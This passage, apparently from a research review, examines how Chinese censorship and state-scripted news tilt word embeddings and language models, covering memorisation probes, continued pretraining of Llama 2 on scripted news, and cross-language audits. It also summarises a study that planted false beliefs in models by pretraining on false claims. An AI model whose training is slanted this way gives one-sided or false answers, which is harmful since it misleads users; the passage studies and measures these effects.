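| People the party denounces | −0.05† | −0.01 | +0.03† |
| Social control | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.03† |
| Surveillance | −0.06† | −0.05† | +0.01 |
| Communist Party | +0.05† | +0.03† | +0.04† |
| Historical events | −0.04† | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| People the party praises | +0.08† | +0.07† | +0.08† |

Only two topics, the party and the people it praises, show the same significant lean with every classifier. The two simpler classifiers also show a lean against freedom, democracy and collective action, but TextCNN, the most accurate of the three, shows no significant difference on any of these topics. Yang and Roberts say their conclusions largely hold when they include neutral headlines. That seems accurate for praise of the party but somewhat overstated for the democratic concepts.

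Social control and surveillance do not support the prediction either. The difference for social control is close to zero with Naive Bayes and barely significant with TextCNN. Surveillance is not among the topics reported to differ significantly in the main analysis. With neutral headlines included, two of the classifiers made Baidu Baike's model more negative about surveillance, the opposite of what a corpus friendly to state surveillance should produce. The target word's vector is averaged with those of the many other words in a headline, which can easily outweigh it.

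### Is censorship the cause?

The headline experiment shows that the choice of encyclopedia can shift a program's judgements without changing its accuracy. It is harder to show that censorship made the encyclopedias different, because they differ in many other ways. Most of Chinese Wikipedia's editors live outside the mainland, and people who vote in competitive elections will probably write about democracy differently whether or not mainland writers are censored. The firewall is partly responsible for who edits Wikipedia, so censorship contributes to this difference, but less directly than when a censor deletes a sentence.

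The two corpora also differ in subject matter and size. Baidu Baike's was more than three times as large as Wikipedia's, and more text usually gives better vectors. In the analogy tests by Li and colleagues, the Baidu Baike embedding answered 34.5% of the history questions correctly, compared with 12.5% for the Wikipedia embedding. Noisier Wikipedia vectors could therefore explain some of the gap in word associations between the two encyclopedias. Noise alone would be unlikely to make associations with the party more positive and those with democracy more negative, but it could obscure or exaggerate the smaller effects.

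The *People's Daily* offers a partial check. If Baidu Baike differs from Wikipedia only because it is bigger or covers more pop stars, its differences should have no particular reason to resemble those of a party newspaper. If state control is the cause, they should. Yang and Roberts ran the same association test on the *People's Daily* and Wikipedia, with these effect sizes (a positive number means that the newspaper's embedding was more favourable, and † again marks a p-value below 0.05):

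| Category | Propaganda words | Evaluative words |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party | +1.39† | +1.22† |
| People the party praises | +1.51† | +1.29† |
| Social control | +0.82† | +0.58† |
| Surveillance | +0.31 | +0.84† |
| Historical events | +0.29 | +0.22† |
| People the party denounces | +0.44 | −0.06 |
| Freedom | −0.29 | −0.51† |
| Democracy | −0.40 | −0.97† |
| Elections | −0.43† | −0.91† |
| Collective action | −0.81† | −0.10 |

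The newspaper closely resembles Baidu Baike on the Communist Party, where effect sizes are above 1 in both comparisons and with both sets of attribute words. Denounced people don't fit the predicted pattern in the newspaper either. With the propaganda words, their p-value was 0.91 in a one-sided test, which means that about nine in ten shuffles leaned further in the predicted direction than the real data did. The two sources are less alike on freedom. The newspaper was clearly less favourable to it than Wikipedia on the evaluative words, where Baidu Baike showed no difference from Wikipedia, and the newspaper's effect with the propaganda words was only about half as large as Baidu Baike's.

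This makes an explanation based on size or pop stars less likely, at least for the party. It is much weaker evidence against the explanation that the differences come from who the writers are. Baidu Baike and the *People's Daily* both come from the mainland, so they would share any difference between mainland and Taiwanese usage even if the state had never interfered with the encyclopedia. A collection of uncensored mainland writing would settle the question, but hardly any exists on this scale. The ten categories are also all political, so the study has no baseline. If the embeddings differed nearly as much on furniture or the weather, the smaller political effects would be much less interesting.

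*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proves that the association test overestimates bias and that its outcome can depend on an arbitrary choice of attribute words. In the paper's example, "door" is more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". The paper also shows that with one word in each target group the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the real difference. The first row of invented cosines for "democracy", compared only with the second, would give −2. Yang and Roberts reduce these problems by using many words per category and two independent sets of attribute words, and the result for freedom suggests that the second set was useful.

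Word frequency causes a further problem. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that the test implicitly assumes the positive and negative attribute words are equally common in the corpus. The length of a Word2Vec vector tends to vary with how often its word appears, and cosine similarity divides by that length. Official Chinese prose uses "stability" often, so this could distort the scores from Baidu Baike and the *People's Daily* more than those from Wikipedia. But such a distortion would tend to move every category in the same direction, and the party and democracy moved in opposite directions. The standardisation step also changes the vector lengths, so Ethayarajh and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over exactly. Frequency probably affects the size of the effects more than it explains the overall pattern.

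A better test of cause would be to change the text and measure how the embedding changes. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, worked out how to do this for single documents. They define a document's contribution as the bias score of an embedding trained on the full corpus minus the score of one trained without that document. Retraining for every document would take too long, so they estimate how the vectors would move if the document's word counts were subtracted. On a simplified version of Wikipedia and twenty years of the *New York Times*, these estimates closely matched the results of retraining.

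The method could show whether Baidu Baike's favourable vectors for the party come mainly from the pages that are allowed to cite only state media. It couldn't measure the effect of deletion, because it works by removing articles and the deleted ones are already missing. To measure that, a researcher could add Wikipedia's articles on the missing subjects to the Baidu Baike corpus, retrain the embedding, and see how far the vectors for democracy or a dissident's name move. Yang and Roberts did neither, so their study gives good evidence that the two encyclopedias produce different associations, but only indirect evidence of how much censorship contributes.

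### Newer models

Word2Vec is also an old method, and it gives each word a single vector. Contextual models such as BERT, an early relative of today's language models, compute a new vector for a word in every sentence, so "democracy" can have different vectors in a party slogan and in a report on a Taiwanese election. Yang and Roberts thought the discrepancies they found would probably affect BERT and its Chinese counterpart ERNIE, but they did not test this.

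*Achieving Semantic Consistency* (2024) compared Word2Vec and BERT on 20 years of *People's Daily* articles and found that BERT kept word meanings more stable from one period to the next, while still picking up subtle changes. Some of the gap between the encyclopedias might therefore come from Word2Vec's instability. Training a contextual model such as BERT on each encyclopedia and repeating the comparison would help check this, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

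In the nearest later work, Ahmed and colleagues trained a contextual model to tell articles from the two encyclopedias apart, and it correctly classified 99.98% of the articles held back from training. A classifier could reach that accuracy through differences in house style and formatting alone, so the result doesn't show whether a contextual model trained on Baidu Baike would also learn to associate democracy with chaos.

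## What state-scripted news does to a model trained on it

Because Yang and Roberts compared two existing encyclopedias, they could not isolate the effect of censorship. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the training text themselves, as Waight and colleagues did in the third of their six studies. They gave a language model extra pretraining on news that the Chinese government had scripted and measured how its answers changed. In their second study, they looked for evidence that commercial models had already trained on such text.

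### Phrases that models complete from memory

Commercial models occasionally reproduce passages from their unpublished training data. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, can reproduce about 1% of its training text. Larger models reproduce more, and any model is more likely to reproduce a passage that appeared many times in training. A test with random sentences from state media would therefore find few matches, even if the model had trained on all of them.

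The researchers instead looked for wording that is common in state-coordinated media and unusual elsewhere. They used sequences of 20 Chinese words, which is close to the length of a typical sentence in scripted news. To choose among them, they used lasso regression, which here predicts from the phrases in a document whether it is state-coordinated or ordinary web text. The method makes this sum as small as possible:

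prediction error + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

Each βⱼ is the weight of one phrase, and λ sets the size of the penalty on the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which leaves the phrases that best separate the two kinds of document. The researchers kept the 1,000 phrases most typical of state-coordinated media and, for comparison, the 1,000 most typical of other Chinese pages in CulturaX, the open web corpus they had searched in their first study. The comparison pages all had a similarity below 0.1 to every state article, a stricter limit than the 0.2 that had counted as a match.

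Each model then received the first ten words of a phrase and had to continue it. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model gave something close to its most probable continuation. They cut the continuation to the length of the real ending and measured how far apart the two were:

normalised edit distance = (fewest one-character changes that turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

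Each change inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The distance is 0 for an exact copy and 1 when nothing useful overlaps. The researchers counted a phrase as memorised if the distance was below 0.4, which allows at most seven changes (0.35) in a 20-character ending.

This cut-off is fairly generous, but requiring an exact copy would reject a continuation that differed only in punctuation. To check the cut-off, two research assistants read 110 pairs of real and generated endings and judged whether each pair shared the same idea, sentence structure and subject, which would suggest copying. They found far fewer copies above 0.4. When the researchers tightened the cut-off to 0.2, about half of the memorised phrases still qualified.

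The five models were GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic. Excluding refusals, they completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for the comparison phrases. The researchers describe all five models as essentially retired in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

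Official Chinese is full of set expressions, so a model might complete a phrase simply because there is only one natural way to finish it. The researchers tested this with Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of cases in which an opening has the i-th possible ending. H is zero if the ending is always the same. In a 5% sample of the Chinese part of CulturaX, 44% of the comparison openings had only one ending, while about 6% of the state openings did. Median entropy was 0.836 for the state phrases and 0.002 for the comparison phrases. The endings of the state phrases were therefore harder to guess, which makes this explanation unlikely. Many of the comparison phrases are website boilerplate, such as notices that reprinting an article does not imply agreement with it.

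Waight and colleagues think the models memorised the state phrases because the state repeats them so often. But in the same sample, they counted a median of 3,469 appearances for the opening of a comparison phrase and only 89 for the opening of a state phrase. If repetition is the reason, the companies' corpora must differ from CulturaX, which outsiders can't check. The companies may strip out boilerplate or collect more official text from other sources.

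It is also unclear whether a memorised slogan shows that a model was trained on scripted news. One of the phrases combines "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era" with several numbered party formulas. Many official documents use that wording, so a model could have learned it without training on any scripted newspaper articles.

A second test addressed this with longer passages. The researchers took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, picked three consecutive sentences at random from each, and gave the models the first half. The models produced 50 successful completions, covering 37 passages. Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of the 50, and its completion of a passage about training legal workers had an edit distance of 0.00. Several other completions are weaker evidence because they come from Xi's messages of condolence,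 after a fire on an airliner in Moscow and the 2020 explosion in Beirut, which follow a formula that a model could learn from similar messages. Because the passages were chosen at random, even this small number of successes suggests that the models were trained on some of these articles in full.

In 2026 the researchers repeated the test with the same 2,000 phrases. Their web page *Memorization Evidence* covers ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-Max. The newer and larger models memorised phrases at higher rates than the models in the paper, and they again memorised more of the state phrases than of the phrases from general web text.

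Part of the increase may come from changes in method. In the repeat, the researchers searched the whole continuation for the best match instead of checking only its beginning, because newer models often write a comment first. This can only add matches. They rescored the older models in the same way, but those models had been limited to 64 tokens, while the new ones could write 256, which gave them more room for a match. The researchers also told the new models to continue the text without comment. Larger models tend to memorise more, so the increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The changes matter less for the comparison between state phrases and web phrases, since each model completed both under the same conditions.

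### Adding scripted news to Llama 2

A model can recite a slogan and still describe the government critically, so memorisation does not show that the text affects a model's answers. The ideal experiment would train a large model twice from scratch, once with state-coordinated media and once without. That would be extremely expensive, and outsiders do not know the companies' training methods well enough to copy them. Waight and colleagues instead continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta with 13 billion parameters.

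Llama 2's original training data contained very little Chinese text, and therefore almost no Chinese state-coordinated media, so the researchers had a nearly clean starting point. A model already trained on years of official news might have changed less after training on more of it. Llama 2 13B was also small enough to train on a single graphics processor but large enough to write coherent answers.

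The researchers trained three copies of the model, each on a different Chinese corpus:

- The first copy received scripted news from Chinese newspapers.
- The second received unscripted news from the same pool of party and commercial newspapers, which the state also controls. For each scripted article, the researchers found an unscripted one of similar length, from the same year and on the same broad topic.
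- The third received general web text from CulturaX of similar length, without pages that resembled the state-coordinated articles.

The researchers matched articles by topic, using categories as broad as "business and finance" or "local politics", so two matched articles could cover quite different events. They dropped about 13% of the scripted articles because they found no match for them. Each final corpus had 41,517 documents.

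To save computing power, they used a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the model's original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, each large table of weights W becomes:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. B has 5,000 rows and 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and 5,000 columns, so training adjusts 320,000 numbers, about 1.3% of the number in W. The width of 32 is called the rank. Results were much the same with a rank of 8.

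The researchers trained the model for 1,000 steps of 64 examples each, or 64,000 examples in total, and saved a copy every 100 steps. They sometimes call these examples documents, but each corpus has only 41,517 documents, so some documents must have supplied more than one example. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the whole run used no more than about 33 million tokens, which is tiny by the standards of pretraining.

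The researchers then gave the saved copies and the original Llama 2 the same short post-training on 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English, so that they would answer questions. Any difference in the answers should therefore come from the added Chinese text, not the post-training.

The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China, in Chinese. They built the questions from a small set of templates, such as whether a given leader was a dictator or a given institution was corrupt, and filled in the names of five leaders and a dozen kinds of institution. OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared each new answer with the original model's answer to the same question and chose the one that reflected better on China. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the new model's answer about 50% of the time.

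### All three corpora raised favourability

After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news and general web text also raised the rate above 50%, but by less.

The 80% measures how often the answers became more favorable to China, not by how much, so a slightly warmer answer counts the same as a complete reversal. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o rate whether each answer, taken on its own, reflected well on China, and scripted news again had the largest effect. The paper's translated answers to two of the questions give some idea of how large the changes were. The trained models had been given all 64,000 examples.

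| Added text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent; they follow the law and are monitored |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy, and its socialist system reflects "people's democracy" | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |
| Unscripted news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system | Yes, but the government may influence results and many rules are unfair |
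| General web text | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government | Yes, China has a multi-party system and voting is free |

The model trained on scripted news produced the warmest description of autocracy, which matches the pattern in the averages. The answers about elections fit that pattern less well. The model trained on general web text produced a rosier and less accurate account than the one trained on unscripted news, whose account at least mentioned unfair rules. Single answers from a model this small are erratic, so the averages are better evidence.

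Comparing the averages for the three corpora helps separate different causes. General web text shows the effect of training the model on more Chinese. Its answers may become more favourable because people in China often write warmly about their country, or because a model that barely knew Chinese now writes fuller answers. The extra effect of unscripted news comes from replacing ordinary web pages with articles from state-controlled newspapers, which differ in both style and subject. Comparing scripted with unscripted news comes closest to isolating the effect of the script, since both sets of articles come from the same newspapers and have similar topics, dates and lengths.

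That last step is therefore the best evidence that scripting has an effect beyond that of ordinary Chinese news. But it understates the state's total influence, because the unscripted articles were subject to the same media controls. The general web text is also an imperfect baseline, because the researchers could remove pages that resembled state-coordinated articles but could not restore what censors had deleted.

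The added text changed the model's answers about China much more than its answers about Germany, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, so the model had not simply become more positive about every government.

### Spillover into other languages

The researchers also asked the model trained on scripted news the questions about China in seven other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. It was weaker in English, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese.

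Shared tokens probably explain this order. Japanese uses many characters that also appear in Chinese, and a model often uses the same token for a character in both languages. Training that changes how the model continues a token in Chinese can therefore affect Japanese. Korean, which mostly uses its own alphabet, shares fewer tokens with Chinese. A user who writes only in Japanese could thus get answers influenced by Chinese state media.

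### How far the result applies to commercial models

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of each article. The added text came at the end of pretraining, and neural networks tend to give more weight to recent examples because new training overwrites some of what came before. Each copy of the model also received only one kind of text at that stage, whereas a company would normally mix Chinese state media with text from thousands of other sources, some of which contradicts it. Recency does not explain the difference between the three corpora's effects, since all three came last, but it may magnify that difference.

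Post-training can also reduce the effect. When the researchers used Chinese translations of the 6,706 instructions instead, the trained models differed less from the original. Commercial developers do far more post-training, often in many languages, which could remove some of the tilt. They would have to measure the tilt first to know.

The experiment also used an older, smaller model. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and today's leading models are much larger. Waight and colleagues reached the same conclusions with Llama 3.1 8B, including the spillover to other languages, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. But Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the version they used is even smaller than the first model, so the replication cannot show what happens in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

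Using GPT-4o as the judge is a smaller worry. It may have learned from Chinese state media, as the memorisation test suggests, but its task was to judge which answer was more favourable, not which was true. Later in the paper, the researchers used human labels to correct GPT-4o's judgements of commercial models' answers to the same questions, and the results hardly changed. The paper's margins of error are a clearer weakness. With 144 questions, a rate of 80% is accurate to about 6 or 7 percentage points, but that margin covers only the choice of questions, not how much the rate would vary if someone trained the model again on a different sample of articles.

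Despite these limits, the direction of the effect is well supported, but its size in commercial models is unknown. The 80% figure comes from a small model that had just been trained on a high concentration of scripted news, so it is not a reliable estimate for ChatGPT or Claude.

### Other experiments with added text

Experiments on other kinds of text support the same basic mechanism. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI produces with its AI, Grok. Both corpora covered the same 52,304 subjects, a much closer match than the broad topics in Waight and colleagues' experiment.

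They then had the trained model argue over five turns with other language models playing users with different political views. After training on Wikipedia, the 8-billion-parameter version was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-leaning user than from a right-leaning one. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points less likely. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the gap fell from 8.6 points to 0.1. This smaller shift could mean that larger models are harder to move, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Elbouanani and colleagues call their method fine-tuning, and like Waight and colleagues, they changed a finished model instead of training one from scratch.

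Added text can change what a model treats as fact as well as its political sympathies. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of language models on plausible false claims paired with the true versions. When 50 to 100% of the claims were false, over 55% of the models' answers flipped from correct to false. The models' overall performance did not collapse, so a developer who ran only general tests might not notice. The false beliefs carried over imperfectly to other languages, much as the favourable tone did in Llama 2. These claims were factual rather than political. False text would rarely make up half of a commercial model's training text about a well-known fact, but the proportion could be much higher on a subject that one government's media dominate.

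Researchers would have plenty of material for similar tests on other states. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a large open web corpus, and found that they made up as much as 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur.

All these experiments added text, but censors also remove it. Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing a language model trained with independent accounts of protests to one trained without them. The evidence that scripted news changes a model's answers is much stronger than the evidence about the effects of deletion.

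## Traces of censored text in models built outside China

Chinese content rules do not bind OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta when they build models for users elsewhere. If their models describe the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese than in English, the training text is a more likely cause than an effort to comply with those rules. Outsiders can't remove the censored text from a commercial model's training data to see what changes, so they have to infer its influence from the model's answers. Two groups of researchers have done this by asking models the same question in two languages, or in two scripts of one language.

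### Why language can serve as a probe

A question in Chinese raises the probability of wording that is common in Chinese text. If a state has shaped the Chinese part of the corpus more than the English part, the model's Chinese answers should lean further towards that state. One way to write this is to split the favourability of an answer, F, into a part that the model carries across languages and a part that depends on the language of the question:

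F(Chinese) = shared part + Chinese part

F(English) = shared part + English part

F(Chinese) − F(English) = Chinese part − English part

The gap between a model's answers in Chinese and English leaves out whatever the two share, including most of what the developer did to the model as a whole. It also leaves out the effect of state text that changes the model's answers in every language. The gap doesn't show which language's answers are skewed either, since an unusually hostile English-language press would widen it just as a scripted Chinese one would.

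Waight and colleagues also tested this idea on vaccine schedules, a non-political subject where they could check the answers. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age a child should receive each dose of various vaccines. Health authorities publish different schedules, so an answer can indicate whose text the model is drawing on. The models most often gave the American age (65% to 78% of the time, depending on the model), partly because many countries recommend the same one. Where a country's advice differed from the American advice, a model was more likely to give the local age if most speakers of the language lived in that country. Asking in a country's language therefore seems to make a model draw more on that country's official text, though it often still follows American text.

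### One language in two scripts

Comparing Chinese with English requires translating the questions, which may slightly change their meaning. Ahmed and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by comparing the Simplified characters used in mainland China with the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The two versions of a prompt have the same words and grammar, but computers store many of the characters under different codes, so a model receives different tokens.

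Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every prompt had the form "Tell me about" followed by a subject. The 1,147 sensitive subjects were 582 keywords from lists of terms that trigger censorship on the Chinese internet, the names of 500 political prisoners, and 65 political, religious and American subjects that they chose by hand. For comparison, they used 491 random nouns that Chinese censors have no reason to block. They sent each prompt ten times in each script. They also repeated the test with English prompts that told the model to answer in one script or the other, to separate the effect of the question's language from that of the answer's.

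In one example, ChatGPT answered a prompt in Simplified characters about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-west China, with a paragraph on their language, music and festivals. It ended with a mention of "tense relations" with the Han majority. The answer to the same prompt in Traditional characters described surveillance, camps and genocide. The researchers picked this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such differences occur. For that they used four measures:

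- **Refusals.** Any significant difference between the scripts in the share of refusals counted as evidence of censorship bias, whichever script had more.
- **Opinion.** A small language model scored how positive and how negative each answer was, and the researchers added the two scores. A lower total in Simplified characters counted as evidence, on the theory that censorship makes text blander.
- **Resemblance to censored text.** A classifier trained on Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia labelled each answer as censored or uncensored. More "censored" labels in Simplified characters counted as evidence.
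- **Word associations.** The researchers trained a relative of Word2Vec on the answers and measured how close each subject lay to 70 positive and 70 negative adjectives. Weaker links to these adjectives in Simplified characters counted as evidence.

The researchers also tested the classifier on 5,039 news articles, in case it had told the two encyclopedias apart by their formatting. It classified 91% of the articles correctly, labelling 93% of those from Chinese state media as censored and 87% of those from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored.

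This shows that the classifier learned more than encyclopedia formatting, but not that it learned to detect censorship, because the two groups of news articles also differ in vocabulary, subject and house style. The same problem affects the models' answers. The researchers converted the answers in Traditional characters to Simplified before scoring, but this can leave Taiwanese expressions in place. A "censored" label probably means that an answer reads like mainland writing, which can happen for reasons other than censorship.

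### Many positive tests, but also for random nouns

Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of censorship bias in all seven models. With four measures, two prompt languages and seven models, they ran 56 tests on the sensitive subjects and another 56 on the random nouns. The p-values in the paper's appendix give these totals:

| Measure | Positive tests, sensitive subjects | Positive tests, random nouns |
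|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 12 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Opinion | 10 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Resemblance to censored text | 7 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Word associations | 3 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| All | 32 of 56 | 21 of 56 |

Of the 56 tests with sensitive subjects, 32 were positive, including at least three of the eight for each model. The researchers argue that the larger number of positive results for sensitive subjects points to censorship as the cause, but nearly all of that difference comes from refusals. On the other three measures combined, 20 of 42 tests were positive for sensitive subjects and 18 of 42 for random nouns. Chance would produce about two positives in 42 tests at the 5% threshold they used, so the models clearly write differently in the two scripts. But they also do so for random nouns, which suggests that much of the difference is unrelated to censorship.

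The opinion measure supports the hypothesis best, with ten positive tests against six. When prompted in Chinese, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also more positive in Simplified characters about subjects the government favours, such as Xi Jinping and the Communist Party. Contrary to the hypothesis, the classifier labelled many of the two Claude models' Traditional answers as censored but almost none of their Simplified ones. The test could only detect a difference in the expected direction, so the results table records this as no evidence of bias.

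### Should a refusal gap count?

The refusal results carry most of the study's case, and most of them run in an unexpected direction. These are the refusals to prompts in Chinese:

| Model | Traditional | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 524 | 726 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 282 | 220 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4,392 | 2,665 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 677 | 905 |
| Llama 3.2 | 267 | 237 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1,511 | 1,078 |
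| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,182 | 2,019 |

Five of the seven models refused more often in Traditional characters than in Simplified, though the difference was not significant for Llama. Five models also refused more often when the prompt was in English and the answer had to be in Traditional characters. Of the 12 positive refusal tests, nine found more refusals in Traditional and three found more in Simplified.

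Ahmed and colleagues count gaps in refusals in both directions because either could mean that a developer's safety training worked differently in the two scripts. That justifies reporting a gap, but it is a poor reason to attribute the gap to censored text. If deletion had left a model with little information about a dissident, the model should refuse more often in Simplified characters, the script from which the text is missing. More refusals in Traditional characters need another explanation, most obviously post-training. Sexual subjects drew the most refusals, and developers outside China have their own reasons to limit models' answers about those.

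A gap towards Traditional characters therefore shouldn't count as evidence of censored training text, and a gap towards Simplified characters is weak evidence at best. Counting only the gaps towards Simplified would reduce the positive tests from 32 to 23. One of the nine Traditional results also looks like an error. Llama 3.2 refused 178 English prompts when told to answer in Traditional characters and 161 when told to answer in Simplified, out of more than 11,000 each. That difference is well within chance, yet the paper gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁹². The test may have included prompts for which Llama didn't answer in the requested characters, of which there were 975 for Traditional and 22 for Simplified.

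### Blinded raters compare Chinese with English answers

In their fourth study, Waight and colleagues had human raters compare GPT-3.5's answers in Chinese and English. In November 2023 they asked the model 261 questions in both languages, 70 about China and 191 about other countries and their leaders. They asked, for example, whether a leader was a dictator and whether a parliament was a "rubber stamp". They then translated each answer into the other language, so that a rater saw both answers in the same language, either Chinese or English, and did not know which one had been translated.

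In a preregistered study, nine research assistants fluent in Chinese chose the answer in each pair that reflected better on its subject. They chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The 52.8% is an average across questions about other countries. On some of these questions, most raters preferred the Chinese answer, and on others most preferred the English one. Language therefore affects GPT-3.5's answers about other countries too, but not consistently in one direction.

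The researchers next used a model as judge to extend the comparison to 828 questions about China, Germany, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Chinese answer about China won 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The researchers note that the larger model from each company had the higher rate. This could be because larger models absorb more of their Chinese training text, but two pairs of models are not enough to establish a trend.

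For several of the models, the Chinese answers were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons. The comparisons showed no clear pattern for the United States and the United Kingdom.

### Questions from real users

Researchers' questions about dictators and rubber stamps may not resemble what people ask, so for the fifth study Waight and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations that people shared in return for free access. In a sample of the Chinese-language prompts, about half of those on Chinese politics were requests for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document. About 30% were requests for information or an opinion, such as how to evaluate the former premier Li Keqiang. They estimated that 1.7% of all Chinese-language conversations in the collection opened with a prompt about Chinese politics.

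The researchers then took 822 WildChat prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and repeated the comparison. All the commercial models they tested were again more favourable in Chinese. The researchers' wording therefore didn't cause the gap, but the gap affects a small share of what people use chatbots for. The WildChat prompts also come from users of one free service, who may differ from Chinese speakers in general.

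### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the media is the cause, the gap should appear in other countries with controlled media and disappear in countries with free media. The sixth study tested this in 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. The researchers measured media control with the World Press Freedom Index, which Reporters Without Borders compiles from questionnaires and counts of abuses against journalists. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet about 134 questions on each country, in English and in its own language. One of the models judged which answer was more favourable to that country.

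The less free a country's press was, the more often the models gave a more favourable answer in its own language. Turkmenistan, Tajikistan, Vietnam and Türkiye were among the countries in the lowest category of the index. In the countries with the freest press, such as Sweden and Estonia, the Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, and the GPT models were somewhat harsher in the local one. The researchers suggest that competing news outlets produce more negative news.

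The researchers also asked the models about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. The pattern mostly disappeared, so the models do not simply give more positive answers about politics in languages such as Turkmen. As a partial exception, answers about China were somewhat more favorable in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The pattern remained when the researchers used Spanish instead of English for comparison, so a slanted English-language press is a less likely explanation. With Chinese as the comparison, it held for every model except Claude 3 Sonnet. Five other measures of media freedom gave broadly similar results.

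The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, whose answers were about equally favourable in both languages. The researchers attributed this to Claude's tendency to avoid judging politicians.

A correlation across 37 countries can't establish the cause. Countries with freer presses also tend to be richer and to put more text online, and several of the least free countries in the sample have languages that models handle poorly. The researchers left out languages that GPT-4o translated badly, and the questions about the United States and China provide a further check. Even so, only ten of the 37 countries fall in the two lowest categories, so each one strongly affects the result.

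### The same audits on newer models

Waight and colleagues repeated both comparisons in 2026. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers seven American models (GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Grok 4 and 4.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro). A panel of six models judged the answers in place of the single judge used earlier. All nine models still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

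The new figures are not directly comparable with the old ones because the researchers changed how they handled refusals. In the original study, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost. In the repeat, they dropped any question that a model refused in either language, which removed 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, often because the models refused to evaluate leaders of countries other than China. This keeps refusals from distorting the comparison of tone, but it limits the results to questions that a model answered in both languages.

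Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss a tilt that the languages share. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones only 59% of the time, but the English answers were already strongly favourable and described China's political system with the official phrase "whole-process people's democracy". Most of the model's tilt is in the shared part of the formula above.

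For *Cross-Model Audit*, the researchers therefore compared models with each other as well as across languages. They treated each model in each language as a separate competitor, 18 in all, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of competitors from the results of paired contests:

P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

Here w is a competitor's strength, and a competitor wins by giving the answer more favourable to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first in both languages. Its strength was about 40 times that of the average competitor, which by the formula means it would beat an average one about 98% of the time. DeepSeek has to follow Chinese content rules, so this result alone is weak evidence about the effect of censored text. But it does show that a small gap between languages doesn't rule out political bias.

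*Cross-National Audit* reports that in the repeat across countries, models still tended to favour countries with less press freedom when asked in those countries' own languages. Refusal rates varied even more than in the original, from 2.5% of questions for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Other explanations for the gap

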